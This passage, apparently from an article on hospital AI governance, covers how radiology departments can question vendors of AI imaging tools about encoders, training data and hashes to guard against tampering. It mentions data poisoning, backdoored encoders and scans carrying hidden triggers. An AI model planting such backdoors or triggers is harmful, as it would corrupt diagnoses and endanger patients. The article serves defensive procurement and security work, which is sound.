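A second US guide may be a better starting point for in-house work. The Health Sector Coordinating Council announced it on June 1 in *Health Sector Publishes Framework A.I. Cybersecurity Governance* (2026). The guide covers how healthcare organisations should govern AI security, including data poisoning and the supply chain. The hospital could also ask its own data scientists the vendor questions. They should be able to name the encoder, produce its hash and say who could change the labels.

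### What radiologists' own guidelines add

In 2025, the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) published cybersecurity guidelines for radiology staff and image archive administrators. Four of the authors discussed the guidelines at SIIM's 2026 meeting. Healthcare in Europe reports that the four identified the supply chain and third-party vendors as vulnerabilities in radiology and wanted safeguards to cover vendors as well as the hospital. SIIM's *Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats*, an advertisement for a webinar on the guidelines, also lists AI-enabled applications among the sources of new risk.

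Reza Forghani, a neuroradiologist and co-author, warned that AI can add or remove artefacts when it reconstructs an image, and so mislead the radiologist. Departments should therefore also question the suppliers of reconstruction software. A tampered reconstruction model could alter the scan before any diagnostic software received it, but a hospital might treat the model as part of the scanner and never review it as AI.

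Forghani also said that staff should never load the contents of USB drives or patients' discs directly into hospital systems. He was worried about malware, but a disc could also carry a scan with a trigger. His advice is sound, though it protects the hospital's computers better than the model's answers, because a malware check wouldn't find a few altered pixels.

These warnings are about where to look. A purchasing team that needs contract wording will find the Council's sample clauses more useful.

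### Whether hospitals could apply these terms

A hospital needs to know which of its products contain AI before it can question their suppliers. The Health Sector Coordinating Council says that many organisations have incomplete or outdated vendor lists, and that many have discovered AI that arrived without a review, for instance through an update to a device they already owned. These claims rest on practitioners' judgement, without supporting figures.

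Nong and colleagues (*Health Affairs*, January 2025) analysed a national survey of 2,425 US hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients' data. Wealthier hospitals and those that built their own models were more likely to have done so. The survey dates from 2023 and covered many kinds of prediction besides imaging, so it is only a rough guide to what radiology departments do today. If two in five hospitals with such models hadn't run a basic accuracy check, few were likely to be auditing a vendor's training process.

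More recent evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. *Healthcare firms fail to monitor AI tools* (Geller, 2026) reports on a DNSFilter study, which found that healthcare firms don't carefully monitor the AI systems they rely on. Providers recognised some of the risks but did too little to make sure the tools worked properly, and their security teams were overstretched. DNSFilter sells security software and so benefits from this conclusion. Geller's summary gives no sample size and mainly covers employees' improper use of AI tools rather than tampered imaging models.

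Completing the guide takes a lot of work. It has 69 AI-specific questions, 25 standard ones for any vendor, and seven for the department that wants the product. That makes 101 questions per product, or about 1,000 for a radiology department with ten products. The Council expects small and rural hospitals to use a shorter baseline set. For tampering, I think four answers matter most: which encoder the product started from, who trained it, who could change the data, and whether the vendor can repeat the training.

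One advantage for imaging departments is that the FDA publishes a list of authorised AI-enabled devices. The guide suggests comparing this list with the hospital's own equipment inventory, which a department with a decent inventory could do in a few days. The comparison would show which products contain AI but not which encoder each one started from, so the hospital would know which vendors to ask.

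### Trade secrets, cost and the replies

Vendors have reasonable objections to some of these terms. A small company's advantage over its rivals may depend largely on its choice of encoder and training data, which a customer could leak. Secrecy can also protect patients. In experiments by Bortsova and colleagues, attackers did much more damage when they knew a model's starting weights.

A hash can reveal which public encoder a vendor used, because anyone can hash the popular ones and look for a match, but a hash of private weights reveals almost nothing. The vendor could give the hash to the hospital under a confidentiality clause, or to a neutral third party. The FDA already mentions a similar arrangement for software, in which an independent agent holds a copy of the source code. An agent that held encoder hashes from several vendors could tell a hospital whether two of its products were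 built from the same encoder, without naming the encoder. If researchers later found a backdoor in that encoder, the agent could alert every affected customer.

Secrecy is a weaker argument against telling regulators, who routinely handle confidential applications. It's also a poor reason for a vendor not to keep the records.

Cost is a more serious objection, particularly for the many manufacturers with only one product. If 200 hospitals each audited a vendor once a year, and each audit took two days of the vendor's staff time, the total would be 400 working days a year, or nearly two full-time employees. One independent audit that all the customers could share would be far cheaper. The Council's sample clause for critical-impact systems already requires an annual SOC 2 report, a standard outside review of a company's security controls. Such a review doesn't normally examine how a neural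 network learned its weights, so customers would have to ask the auditor to add that.

Recording the encoder's name, source and hash takes very little effort, and the vendor has to do it only once per version. It seems fair to expect this of every vendor and to reserve audits and repeated training for products that could do serious harm when used without human supervision.

Sometimes a vendor can't answer questions about training data because its own supplier never disclosed it. The FDA accepts that licences and supplier agreements can keep a manufacturer from controlling source code, and it lets manufacturers explain why they can't provide SBOM information. A hospital could similarly accept "unknown" as an entry, which would still be informative, especially if a competing product had a complete record.

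Rollback adds cost and can also conflict with security updates. Hospitals want to be able to return to an older model, but the FDA warns that attackers can use downgrades to undo security fixes. It suggests that manufacturers allow downgrades only in exceptional cases and specially sign each one they authorise. Vendors could reduce the conflict by packaging the model weights separately from the rest of the software, so that a hospital could restore an older model without losing recent security patches.

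Bargaining power may matter more than any of these arguments. The Council complains of vendors that offer one-sided contracts and shift risk to their customers. A large hospital group can refuse those terms, but a rural hospital may have to accept them or go without the product. Smaller hospitals would do better to negotiate together from one short list of demands, with the encoder's hash as the first item.
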